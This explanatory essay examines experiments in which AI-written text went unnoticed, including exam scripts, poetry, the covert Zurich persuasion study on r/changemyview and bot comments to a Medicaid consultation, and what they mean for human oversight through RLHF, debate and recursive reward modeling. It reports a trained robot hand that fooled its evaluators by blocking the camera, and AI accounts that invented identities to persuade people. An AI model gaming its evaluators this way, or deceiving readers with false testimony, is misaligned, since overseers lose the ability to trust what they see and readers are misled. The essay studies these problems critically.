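# Experiments in which AI-written text went unnoticed, and what they show about human oversight of AI

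## What a test with hidden AI text can measure

Since 2019 researchers have been testing whether people notice text written by large language models, which are programs that write by predicting, a fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. The researchers usually take human writing that somebody already reads and judges, such as exam scripts, forum comments, letters to a government agency or papers sent to a journal. They add some machine-written items under ordinary-looking names and see whether anyone objects. Usually few people do. For example, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports that markers at the University of Reading flagged four of the 63 exam submissions that the model GPT-4 had written.

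People draw two conclusions from results like this. The much safer one is about authorship. *Reimagining pharmacology education*, a review of teaching methods, repeats the Reading result and concludes that unsupervised written assessment is vulnerable. That follows fairly directly, since an exam script is worth little if the examiner cannot rely on the candidate having written it. The more ambitious conclusion is that people cannot evaluate AI output, and so could not supervise AI systems by reading it. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* has a title that suggests this broader issue, but the paper is about whether readers can tell human texts from AI texts.

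The ambitious conclusion depends on the assumption that a reader who cannot tell who wrote a text also cannot tell whether it is good or true. Nothing in the experiment's design supports that assumption.

### Three abilities

Provenance detection means telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Quality evaluation means judging how good a piece of work is, whoever wrote it. Error detection means finding specific faults, such as a false claim or a bug.

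Recognising AI-written text and spotting errors in it are separate skills, and a reader can have one without the other. Suppose a chatbot writes a leaflet that gives ten times the safe dose of a drug. A pharmacist would correct the figure without knowing whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, while the pharmacist's teenage son might recognise the chatbot's style but not realise that the dose is unsafe.

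Some studies have measured two of the abilities together, and the results did not match. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, people trying to lose weight read short messages of encouragement and advice. In the second phase, they mistook half of the AI-written messages for human-written ones. They still rated the human-written messages as more helpful, but the gap was about 0.15 standard deviations, which is too small to rely on much.

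Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked 1,634 people to read ten poems each. According to Smithsonian Magazine, five were by a famous poet and five were imitations of that poet by ChatGPT-3.5. The readers did slightly worse than chance at telling the two apart. In a second experiment, readers rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, clearly thinks they judged the poems badly. Porter and Machery more mildly suggest that non-experts find simple poems easier to follow and so easier to like. This disagreement is about poetry, and the authorship guesses cannot settle it.

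Quality ratings also have a weakness, because they can reflect the surface of a text. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, readers compared ten pairs of texts, each with one text written by a human and one by AI. They saw no difference in quality in six pairs, preferred the AI text in three and preferred the human text in one. In the three pairs where they preferred the AI text, the human text was informal, with typos and unfinished sentences. The readers noticed a real difference, but their ratings don't show whether they would have caught a false statement in a tidy paragraph.

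Provenance tests are appealing partly because the experimenter planted the AI texts and so already knows the correct answers. Testing error detection requires someone to plant errors or find all those already present, and testing quality evaluation requires someone to establish first which work is better, often by asking experts who may disagree.

In daily life, readers also use their sense of whether a text is AI-written as a stand-in for judging its quality. In an exchange under a post by midtermist12 on the Effective Altruism Forum, one side complained that when an article has an AI tone, readers can't tell whether it was carefully considered or generated from a ten-word prompt. The other side accepted that tone is a fair reason to stop reading, but objected to marking an article down for its origin after reading it and weighing its content. Both positions seem right, and they show why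 flagging a text as AI-written can be a poor guide to what a reader thinks of the work, since the reader may have flagged it without evaluating it.

### Covert tests and prompted tests

In a covert test, readers do not know that AI text is present, while in a prompted test the experimenter asks them which texts are AI-written.

A covert test is useful because people behave as they normally would, with their normal workload and something at stake. But the experimenter sees only flags, meaning open reports that a text may be AI-written. To flag a hidden text, a reader has to read it with some care, notice something odd, attribute the oddity to AI rather than to a weak student or a hired ghostwriter, feel sure enough to say so, find somewhere to report it, and think the trouble worthwhile. If any of these steps fails, the experimenter sees no flag, so the lack of a flag doesn't show that the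 reader suspected nothing.

*Generative AI tools in reflective essays* describes how this looks from the marker's side. Teaching assistants on a first-year course wrote to the course leaders about essays that seemed to have more than one author. One assistant thought part of an essay was "posh" and read like a postgraduate's work, while the rest read like the student's own. The marking software gave estimates of the share of AI text, such as 43% or 29%, with a warning to treat them cautiously. The team acted on some of its suspicions, which raised a series of ethical dilemmas. A busier team might have let the matter drop.

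Hidden AI text can also go unnoticed because reviewers hardly read it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on institutions that must review more AI output than they can handle, argues that overloaded reviewers keep approving things. They approve or reject in batches with little examination, or go by the applicant's affiliation and reputation. If a hidden text gets through such a process, that is a serious finding about the institution, but very weak evidence of what its reviewers could have noticed with more time.

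Flags are ambiguous too, because a reader can flag a text without recognising it as AI-written. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being AI-written, leaves open whether the accusers recognised AI text, misattributed human text, or did some of each. In the Reading experiment, any report of poor academic practice counted as a detection, and only two of the four flags mentioned AI.

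A prompted test requires every reader to answer, so suspicions don't go unreported. But it distorts the result in other ways, because the readers are now looking for AI text, they often know or guess that about half the texts are AI-written, and a wrong accusation has no consequences for them. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) similarly criticizes benchmarks for detection software because they rarely specify the institution, the evidence available at the moment of decision or the consequence of a mistake. A prompted test therefore comes closer to measuring how well readers can detect AI text when they try, while the result of a covert test also depends on their attention and willingness to speak up. Both test whether readers can detect a text's origin, and neither measures quality or errors unless the experimenter adds a separate measure, as Scarfe and colleagues did in a way by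 recording the grades.

### Hit rates, false alarms and base rates

The hit rate is the share of AI texts that a reader calls AI. The false alarm rate is the share of human texts that the reader wrongly calls AI. Neither rate means much without the other, since a marker who calls every text AI has a hit rate of 100%. Covert tests often report how many of the planted AI texts readers flagged but leave out how many of the human texts they flagged.

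The AUC, short for "area under the curve", combines the two rates in a single number. It is the chance that a judge rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human text, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. For a judge who only answers yes or no, the AUC equals (1 + hit rate − false alarm rate) / 2. In the weight-loss study the hit rate was 50%. The published figures for human messages add up to only 90%, so the false alarm rate lies between 27.5% and 37.5%, and the AUC between 0.56 and 0.61, a little better than guessing.

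When half the texts are AI-written, the AUC of yes-or-no answers equals their accuracy. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that the poetry readers were 46.6% accurate, so their AUC was about 0.47. Readers who could not perceive any difference between the two kinds of poem would have scored 0.5. A score reliably below that means that the readers perceived a difference but interpreted it backwards. Porter and Machery suggest that they mistook the complexity of human poems for machine incoherence.

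The last term is the base rate, the share of all texts in the pool that are AI-written. What a reader should do with a suspicion depends on it. For example, a marker with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30% has an AUC of 0.70, far better than chance. If 50 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and the marker acts on every suspicion, the marker catches 35 of the 50 AI essays and wrongly accuses 285 of the 950 honest students. Only about 11% of the 320 accusations are right.

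Before reading, the odds that an essay is AI-written are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. This marker is 70/30 times as likely to suspect an AI essay as a human one, so a suspicion multiplies the odds by about 2.3, to roughly 1 to 8. Accusing a student at those odds makes sense only if one undetected cheat is worse than eight innocent students facing a misconduct hearing, and few people would think so. Staying silent is therefore reasonable, even for a marker who can tell AI essays from human ones better than chance.

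The same marker looks quite different in other pools:

| AI-written essays in 1,000 | Caught | Wrongly accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 297 | 2% |
| 50 | 35 | 285 | 11% |
| 200 | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| 500 | 350 | 150 | 70% |

The bottom row is the typical prompted test. The rows above it are closer to a covert test, where the experimenter adds a few AI texts to a large human pool (about 5% of each exam at Reading). A reader could do fairly well in a prompted test and, with the same skill, flag nothing in a covert one. For even half of the accusations to be correct at a base rate of 5%, the marker in the example would have to keep the hit rate at 70% and lower the false alarm rate to 3.7%.

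False alarms also affect some writers more than others. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a finding that widely used detection programs labelled more than half of the essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. A marker who has heard of that result has one more reason not to report a suspicion.

### When nobody flags anything

When a covert test ends with no detections, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit on the probability of detection. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*.

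If each hidden text has the same probability *p* of being flagged, the chance that none of *n* texts is flagged is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 100 hidden texts and no flags, the true flagging rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Doctors know the rule well. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had begun to report long series of operations without complications. The rule gives a worst case, but Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, point out that the most plausible value is much lower. They propose 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate, or 0.4% for 100 trials.

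The rule fails in several ways that matter for hidden-text experiments, and the first is that it doesn't hold for small samples. Eypasch and colleagues state it for *n* above 30. Smaller samples require solving the equation exactly, which often gives a loose bound. Someone who gets three fake papers past three journals has shown, with 95% confidence, only that journals detect such papers less than 63% of the time.

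It also fails when the trials are not independent. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, lists the conditions as independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Suppose six markers get ten AI essays each and flag none of the 60. The naive bound is 3/60, or 5%. But some markers may flag everything suspicious while others never flag anything, so that a marker's second essay adds no information to the first. In that extreme case there have been only six trials, and the bound is 39%. Thompson and colleagues (2022) describe the general problem in medical trials that assign whole groups of patients together. Observations from one group resemble each other, and an analysis that ignores this gives confidence intervals that are too narrow. The same problem can arise with essays from a single prompt, which also resemble each other.

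Constant probability is also doubtful because readers differ in skill. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that people who use language models daily for writing identify AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy, while most readers perform near chance. A bound from one panel of readers does not apply to a panel with different habits, or to the output of a different model.

The rule's most important limit is that it bounds only what the experimenter counted. A covert test counts flags, and the rate of private suspicion can be much higher. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that doctors report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to estimate how common a side effect is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that when a study finds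 no adverse effects, reviewers ask how thorough its detection methods were. For hidden text, this means asking whether the experimenter interviewed readers afterwards and whether readers had an easy way to raise doubts at the time.

### What RLHF and scalable oversight assume about people

These experiments matter for AI safety because developers rely on human judgement to shape AI systems. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides it into three steps. People compare or rate samples of the model's output. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

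Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its modern form, and their paper is unusually clear about what it requires of people. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. A person who could not program a backflip could still recognise one, and about an hour of such comparisons was enough to teach it. The contractors' choices entered the mathematics as follows. If clips A and B have true rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

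e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)),

with an allowance for carelessness: one time in ten the person answers at random. So even when A is overwhelmingly better, the model of the human rater picks it only 95% of the time.

The assumption is therefore that people can recognise better output when they see it, and that their mistakes are random. Random mistakes average out over enough comparisons, but a model learns a consistent bias more thoroughly as the data grows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example that, when judging answers to factual questions, people often prefer an assertive wrong one. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand whose trainers wanted it to grasp an object but saw only flat images. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked the same as grasping.

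Those trainers knew that they were watching a machine, and everyone who rates a chatbot's answers for a living knows that a machine wrote them. The judgement that RLHF depends on doesn't involve detecting AI text, so a reader's failure to detect it doesn't affect the assumption. Who wrote the feedback does matter, though, because the developer needs it to come from people, and Casper and colleagues note that workers increasingly pass such tasks to chatbots.

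RLHF without assistance works only on tasks that people can reliably judge. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot fully check unaided, usually by giving them help from AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". A 2016 definition was about making good use of limited human attention. These are separate problems, since a supervisor can lack time, skill, or both.

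Each method replaces the assumption behind RLHF with a weaker one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They concede that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer can be as hard as finding it, but argue that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation. For tasks too complex to evaluate directly, they propose recursion, in which people train simpler AI assistants that help them evaluate the next system. The assumption must then hold at every stage, and the assistants must be trustworthy.

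*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In one example, the first system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the second recommends Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. They continue until they reach a statement that the judge can settle, so the judge never has to survey the whole question. The scheme needs a competent judge, and it works only if, in the paper's words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a suggestion that debate helps only if the judge has some minimum level of ability. It also describes arguments so tangled that an honest opponent cannot efficiently point to the false step.

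In a third approach, people, or models trained on their judgements, check each step of the reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the evidence for this approach is strongest where individual steps have verifiable answers, as in mathematics, and notes that open-ended work often has no such answers.

All of these still end in a human judgement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls this a "dependency trap", because people want AI help where their own judgement is unreliable but need that judgement to tell whether the help is sound. Evaluators are more likely to defer too much when they believe the system knows more than they do. Experiments with human judges have begun to test these assumptions directly, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

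## AI comments on Reddit's r/changemyview, 2024–2025

Tests of AI text on public forums go back to 2020, when OpenAI gave selected users access to GPT-3, a language model far more fluent than its predecessors. Two well-known cases of supposedly undetected AI text date from that year, and some readers detected it in both. That summer Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, used GPT-3 to write a self-help blog under a pseudonym, and one post reached the top of Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. A few commenters guessed that GPT-3 had written it, and other users downvoted their comments. In October an account running on GPT-3 posted roughly one answer a minute for about a week on r/AskReddit, a forum with tens of millions of members. MIT Technology Review ran the story under a headline about no one noticing, although Philip Winston, a software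 engineer, had thought the long answers were appearing too quickly. He traced them to a GPT-3 service, whose developer then blocked the account.

Unlike the 2020 tests, the University of Zurich's experiment on another Reddit forum, r/changemyview, used random assignment and a comparison with human writers. The researchers mainly wanted to know how persuasive AI comments are, and found only incidentally that nobody noticed them.

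### How the experiment worked

On r/changemyview, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich team posted AI-written comments in these discussions under ordinary-looking usernames. The researchers, who asked the moderators not to name them, describe the method in *Can AI Change Your View?*, a short draft they wrote while the experiment was still running.

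A model first screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models that wrote the reply received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

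The system generated 16 candidate replies to each post, and a model chose among them in a knockout tournament. A researcher then checked that the winning reply was not harmful or unethical before it was posted. Readers therefore saw replies that had been selected by a model and approved by a person, not a chatbot's ordinary output. The draft paper does not report how many replies the researchers rejected.

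### How often the comments changed a view

The team commented on 1,061 posts. It left out those that somebody later deleted, which removed more than half and left 478.

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% | 98th | 96th |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% | 88th | 75th |
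| Ordinary comments | 3% | 2–3% | – | – |

The baseline in the bottom row is the share of other users' direct replies to a post that led to a delta anywhere in the discussion beneath them. A popular post may draw dozens of replies, with only one or two earning a delta, so a rate of 3% per reply does not mean that people on the forum rarely change each other's minds. The average includes hastily written comments, whereas each AI comment had won a 16-way tournament, so the comparison favors the AI.

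The two percentile columns are a fairer comparison. They compare the AI's rate with the rates of individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The experts among them had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The personalised comments did better than 98% of these experts, so the hurried comments included in the average cannot explain the whole result. The team also reports that the result holds across topics and after adjusting for how soon a comment appeared.

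Personalisation made little or no difference, but with about 160 posts in each condition, the experiment was too small to detect a modest advantage. The model trained on the forum's own successful arguments wrote the least persuasive comments. Even if this training helped the comments blend in better, that did not make them more persuasive.

Several doubts remain about the size of the effect. The draft does not state whether the human baseline also left out posts about recent events. The experiment ran through an American election and its aftermath, when such posts were common and deltas on them were perhaps unusually hard to earn. Dropping deleted posts could bias the result in either direction, since people might delete a post because they lost the argument or because nobody argued well against them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment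 on Reddit Users* (2025) allows a rough check, as it gives the researchers' total of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments. That is 7.7%, well below the headline rates but still nearly three times the baseline.

A delta also shows only that the poster said publicly, during the conversation, that a comment changed their view. Some posters may award one out of politeness, and the draft reports no follow-up to see whether the change lasted. The researchers nevertheless write that their best rate approaches thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI, which is a strong claim to base on 478 forum posts.

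A more basic objection is that the AI was allowed to invent personal experiences. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes a prompt that the team had planned to use. It prohibited lying about facts and real events but added that "you are allowed to make up a persona" and share details of past experiences. One account described a Hispanic wife, her parents from El Salvador and the family's views on immigration, but none of these people existed. Willison points out that debaters who can invent a life story might beat those who must stick to their own, whether they are humans or machines. The experiment had no group of humans with the same permission and no AI condition without it. It therefore shows that this system was persuasive when allowed to invent experiences, but not how much of that came from the quality of its arguments.

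### Invented identities

The best evidence of what the comments contained is *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), which analysed an archive of 1,532 of them. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the identities, appeals to authority and reasoning errors in each comment. In 657 comments (42.9%), the writer claimed a social or professional identity or a formative experience. All of these claims were false, because the writer was a program. The study also found appeals to first-hand experience in 64.7% of comments, references to outside sources such as laws or research reports in 74.8%, and formal credentials in only 3.9%. The comments typically read as if written by someone with direct experience of the problem. In one, the writer claims to work in tech and to have met construction workers who explain social issues better than most political analysts.

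In earlier studies of the same forum, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. This suggests that the AI comments had a recognisable style, but Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare them with human replies in the same discussions, and they say this comparison is still needed. They also checked their identity labels fairly lightly, reviewing 50 positive and 50 negative cases and finding no systematic errors.

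The labels for faulty reasoning were checked more thoroughly, though on the same cases used to revise the instructions. The abstract lists confirmation bias first among the common errors, but only 24.4% of comments received that label. Many more were labelled as inferring how common something is from a vivid example (43.8%) or arguing from resemblance to a stereotype (40.5%).

Readers had no way to check the invented identities, such as that of a shelter worker describing what she had seen, because everybody on the forum uses a pseudonym. A human liar would have been just as hard to catch. A poster who awarded a delta to such a comment may have reasoned well from false testimony, so the delta is not evidence that the poster could not evaluate an argument. False testimony is still a real danger, and AI makes it worse because one operator can now produce hundreds of invented witnesses.

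The references to outside sources would make a much better test, because readers could have looked them up. If many of the cited studies did not exist or did not find what the comments claimed, and posters still awarded deltas, the posters would have failed to detect errors. Jaidka and Ahmed count the references but do not verify them or examine which comments earned deltas.

Unlike other readers, the researchers knew that every comment was AI-written. They checked each one for harm before posting it and approved, among others, a first-person account by a supposed victim of statutory rape. What they considered harmless appalled many other people once it became public, so knowing that a text was AI-written did not settle whether it was acceptable.

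### Whether anyone noticed

According to the draft, users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". The researchers take this as confirmation that people struggle to tell AI text from human text. But users may have suspected AI without saying so, and the researchers could read only public replies, not the private reports that users send to moderators. They also do not explain in the draft how they searched the replies.

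The forum's rules probably discouraged users from voicing suspicions in public. The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 in a post titled *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They expected readers to wonder how to discuss fake AI accounts without violating Rule 3, and assured them that the rule would not prevent it under that post. This assurance would be unnecessary unless the rule normally did prevent such discussion. The post does not quote the rule and appeared about a month after the experiment ended, so the rule's exact wording during the experiment is uncertain.

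At least one user may have broken the rule and had his comment removed. On Lemmy, a network of Reddit-like forums, a participant in a discussion under a comment by FauxLiving reported that a user had complained that moderators deleted his comment for calling one of the accounts a bot. Nobody has confirmed this anonymous, secondhand report. If it is true, the claim that users never raised concerns is false, and the moderators deleted evidence against it.

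A better-documented case of suspicion comes from Logan MacGregor, who joined the moderators around the time the experiment ended. He told the podcast Community Signal that as an ordinary member he had kept running into one of the accounts. He first took it for a foreign government's disinformation campaign, but its comments did not fit that theory, and he concluded that it was a bot. He did not report it, and later felt bad about that. MacGregor was speaking after the experiment had become public, so he may have remembered being more certain than he was. Still, he would count in the researchers' data as a user who noticed nothing.

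Reporting might not have achieved much anyway. MacGregor says that the forum receives tens of thousands of comments a day and that the moderators had recruited him because they could not keep up with the reports. Ho's Washington Post story, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, gives the researchers' own estimate that they posted 10 to 15 times a day, against a forum total of 7,000. Even on that lower count, at most about one post in 500 was theirs. If theirs had been the only AI text on the forum, a reader who flagged 70% of AI comments and 30% of human ones would have been right in about one accusation in 200. But MacGregor says that the moderators constantly shut down other bots. Those bots make an accusation more likely to be right, but they also mean that some comments in the "human" baseline may have come from machines.

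The researchers set up 34 accounts, and according to Ho, Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks, so that they could still post but nobody else saw the posts. 404 Media attributes the bans to automated spam filters. The platform caught most of the accounts as suspicious early in the experiment, and human readers had a fair chance to judge only the other 13. The bans do not show that Reddit recognised the comments as AI-written, because a spam filter may flag an account for its behaviour, regardless of who wrote its text, and Reddit later said that it had not known about the experiment.

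Published counts of the comments and accounts differ:

| Source | Comments | Posts or threads | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | – | 1,061, of which 478 analysed | – |
| 404 Media | 1,783 | – | 34, of which 21 shadow-banned |
| CMV Mod Team | – | – | 13 still active |
| Jaidka and Ahmed | 1,532 | 1,515 | 33 |

The account numbers are consistent, since 34 accounts minus the 21 that were banned leaves the 13 that the moderators listed. Jaidka and Ahmed mention 34 accounts in one place and 33 in another, perhaps because the archive contains nothing from one account. The archive also seems to be missing about 250 comments, and Reddit had removed hundreds by the time 404 Media published its story.

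None of these sources explains the gap between 1,061 posts and 1,515 threads. The most likely reason is that the researchers left out comments by the shadow-banned accounts, which the posters never saw, while the archive includes them. If so, readers never saw some of the invented identities that Jaidka and Ahmed counted. Their dataset also lists five Reddit forums, so a few comments may come from outside r/changemyview. None of this affects the persuasion rates, which are based on the 478 posts.

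If no one flagged the AI comments in any of the 1,061 threads, the rule of three would put the flagging rate below about 0.3%, but that estimate treats comments from 13 accounts as independent and ignores a forum rule that probably prohibited flagging. The experiment is good evidence that an operator can run AI accounts on a busy, well-moderated forum for four months without a public scandal, but it is weak evidence about how many readers suspected AI.

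### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, then told the forum on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the researchers had posted it without asking permission. The moderators also objected to accounts that posed as a trauma counsellor and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They accused the researchers of switching from the "values based arguments" that an ethics commission had authorised to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

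The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the question was important and that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. The university's ethics commission at first largely sided with them. It issued a formal warning to the principal investigator, but considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their value. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calls the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen.

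Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university says its ethics committee had told the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but that such advice is not binding. The same story quotes the prompt for guessing users' personal details, which falsely stated that these users had given informed consent.

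The researchers then decided not to publish. Apart from an apology, this was what MacGregor had wanted most. He thinks they meant well, but he feared that a prominent publication would encourage other researchers to experiment on the forum. One drawback is that the most widely cited numbers on AI persuasion "in the wild" come from an anonymous draft, so doubts about its baseline and deleted posts are hard to resolve.

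The moderators did not oppose all research. They pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were, without deceiving anyone. An offline test like this cannot show whether people would notice AI comments in an ordinary discussion, but it can measure whether the arguments are persuasive, which was the Zurich team's main question.

### A bot that announced itself

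Another way to avoid deception is to tell people that they are talking to an AI. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) tested the effect of this. In the study, also from the University of Zurich, groups of four or five people spent ten minutes in a purpose-built chatroom discussing whether doctors and hospitals should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot called Alex compared the conversation with a list of arguments, picked one that nobody had raised and asked whether the group had considered it. The researchers counted how many different arguments each participant mentioned.

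A first study with 1,786 people presented the bot, Alex, as an ordinary participant or as a moderator, without mentioning AI. A second, with 2,611 people, added versions labelled "AI Participant" and "AI Moderator". Groups there produced an average of 15.4 distinct arguments without the bot, 16.6 with the AI moderator and 17.4 with the unlabelled moderator. The difference between the two moderators was not statistically significant, and Vuk and colleagues conclude that the AI label does not affect the results.

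That is a little too strong. Measured per participant, the labelled moderator's effect was about a third smaller than the unlabelled one's (0.15 against 0.23 standard deviations), though a reduction of that size was not statistically distinguishable from none. Comparing the two participant versions doesn't help, because in the second study neither had a significant effect for a label to weaken. Two of the researchers had written the explanations that Alex posted, and the language model only worked out which arguments were missing. The study therefore tested how people respond to human-written text with an AI label on it, which is almost the reverse of the experiment on r/changemyview.

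Even so, it shows that a bot can influence a discussion without hiding what it is. A labelled bot might not win as many deltas, since changing somebody's mind is harder than raising an argument that nobody has mentioned, and a label makes it easy for users to leave the discussion. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes comments posted on YouTube from an account that admitted to being an AI. The account had some long debates with users, but the paper says the admission very likely put others off. One user replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and did not come back.

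## Machine-written comments and letters sent to officials, 2019–2023

Officials are less free than Reddit users to ignore a comment they find odd, at least in principle. An American agency that proposes a rule must consider the relevant comments it receives, and legislators are supposed to listen to the people they represent. In two experiments before ChatGPT existed, officials received machine-written text. Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, submitted comments to a federal consultation in 2019, and Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, emailed state legislators in 2020. Kreps and Kriner's study is much more informative because they also sent human-written letters and compared the replies.

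### A thousand comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan

Medicaid is the American public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. A state that wants to depart from the federal rules must apply for a waiver, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) invites public comment on the application. In 2019 Idaho applied for a waiver that would tie coverage to work reporting requirements. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), the undergraduate, Weiss, had learned how much advocacy groups value these consultations and realised how easily bots could flood them.

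Weiss reports in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that he took the smallest version of GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, and trained it further on 18,896 comments about similar waivers in 17 other states, after replacing their place names and governors with Idaho's. The model produced 179,034 comments. Weiss looked through 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 he considered most coherent and relevant.

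His program submitted the 1,001 comments over four days in late October. They made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments CMS received. After 897 submissions the website stopped responding to his laptop, so he sent the other 104 through IP addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. He couldn't tell whether CMS or a network provider had blocked him. On 4 November, the first working day after the consultation closed, he told CMS what he had done and withdrew the comments. He had ended each one with one of ten short tags so that CMS could find them.

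The website accepted all 1,001 AI comments, but this means very little. The form consisted of a text box and a button, and CMS reserved the right to delete comments that were obscene, threatening or otherwise inappropriate. The 809 comments from other people are not a useful comparison group, because the website accepted all of those too. Weiss also gives no evidence that any official had read the AI comments before he withdrew them. If somebody had read all 1,001 and flagged none, the rule of three would put the flagging rate below 0.3%, but the calculation can include only comments that somebody read, and there may have been none.

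### Weiss's survey

Weiss tested whether people could recognise the bot comments by recruiting readers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They first had to sort six easy examples, including three bot comments he had picked for being irrelevant or incoherent. Of 198 people, 108 got at least five right. Each of the 108 then judged 20 comments drawn from a pool of 50 bot and 50 human ones.

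They were right 49.63% of the time. The abstract describes this as their accuracy on the bot comments, but it is their accuracy on bot and human comments combined. They labelled about a third of each kind as bot-written, 31.1% of the bot comments and 33.3% of the human ones, which gives an AUC of about 0.49.

The spread of scores suggests that this average does not hide a few skilled readers among many poor ones. If everyone had guessed on all 20 comments, the standard deviation would have been about 11.2 percentage points. It was 10.4, and nobody got more than 15 right.

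The test was hard for readers, though. Weiss had already thrown out the worst half of the output he read, the comments were all under 500 characters, and readers spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each. The human comments also contained mistakes that readers often took for signs of a bot. Some began with "[Insert Comment Here]", apparently left over from a campaign's template, and others confused Medicaid with Medicare. The survey is good evidence that hurried readers could not tell selected GPT-2 comments from human ones in 2019, but CMS staff who knew the subject and had more time might have done better.

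It also did not ask whether the comments made sense. One comment that Weiss submitted mentions a daughter who was laid off a week after her termination. Another says that the state is offering people "nothing but the minimum wage an additional 20 hours a week", and no survey reader who saw it attributed it to a bot. They may have noticed that it was muddled and reasonably assumed that a confused person had written it.

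Many of the comments contained real arguments. By Weiss's account, they resembled the arguments that had led courts to overturn work requirements in other states. CMS has to reject a waiver that doesn't advance Medicaid's objectives, and an argument that a waiver fails this test is equally good whether a person or a program wrote it. The same isn't true of invented testimony, such as the comment from a supposed Idaho social worker with over 35 years' experience. As with the invented identities on Reddit, careful reading could not have revealed that she was made up.

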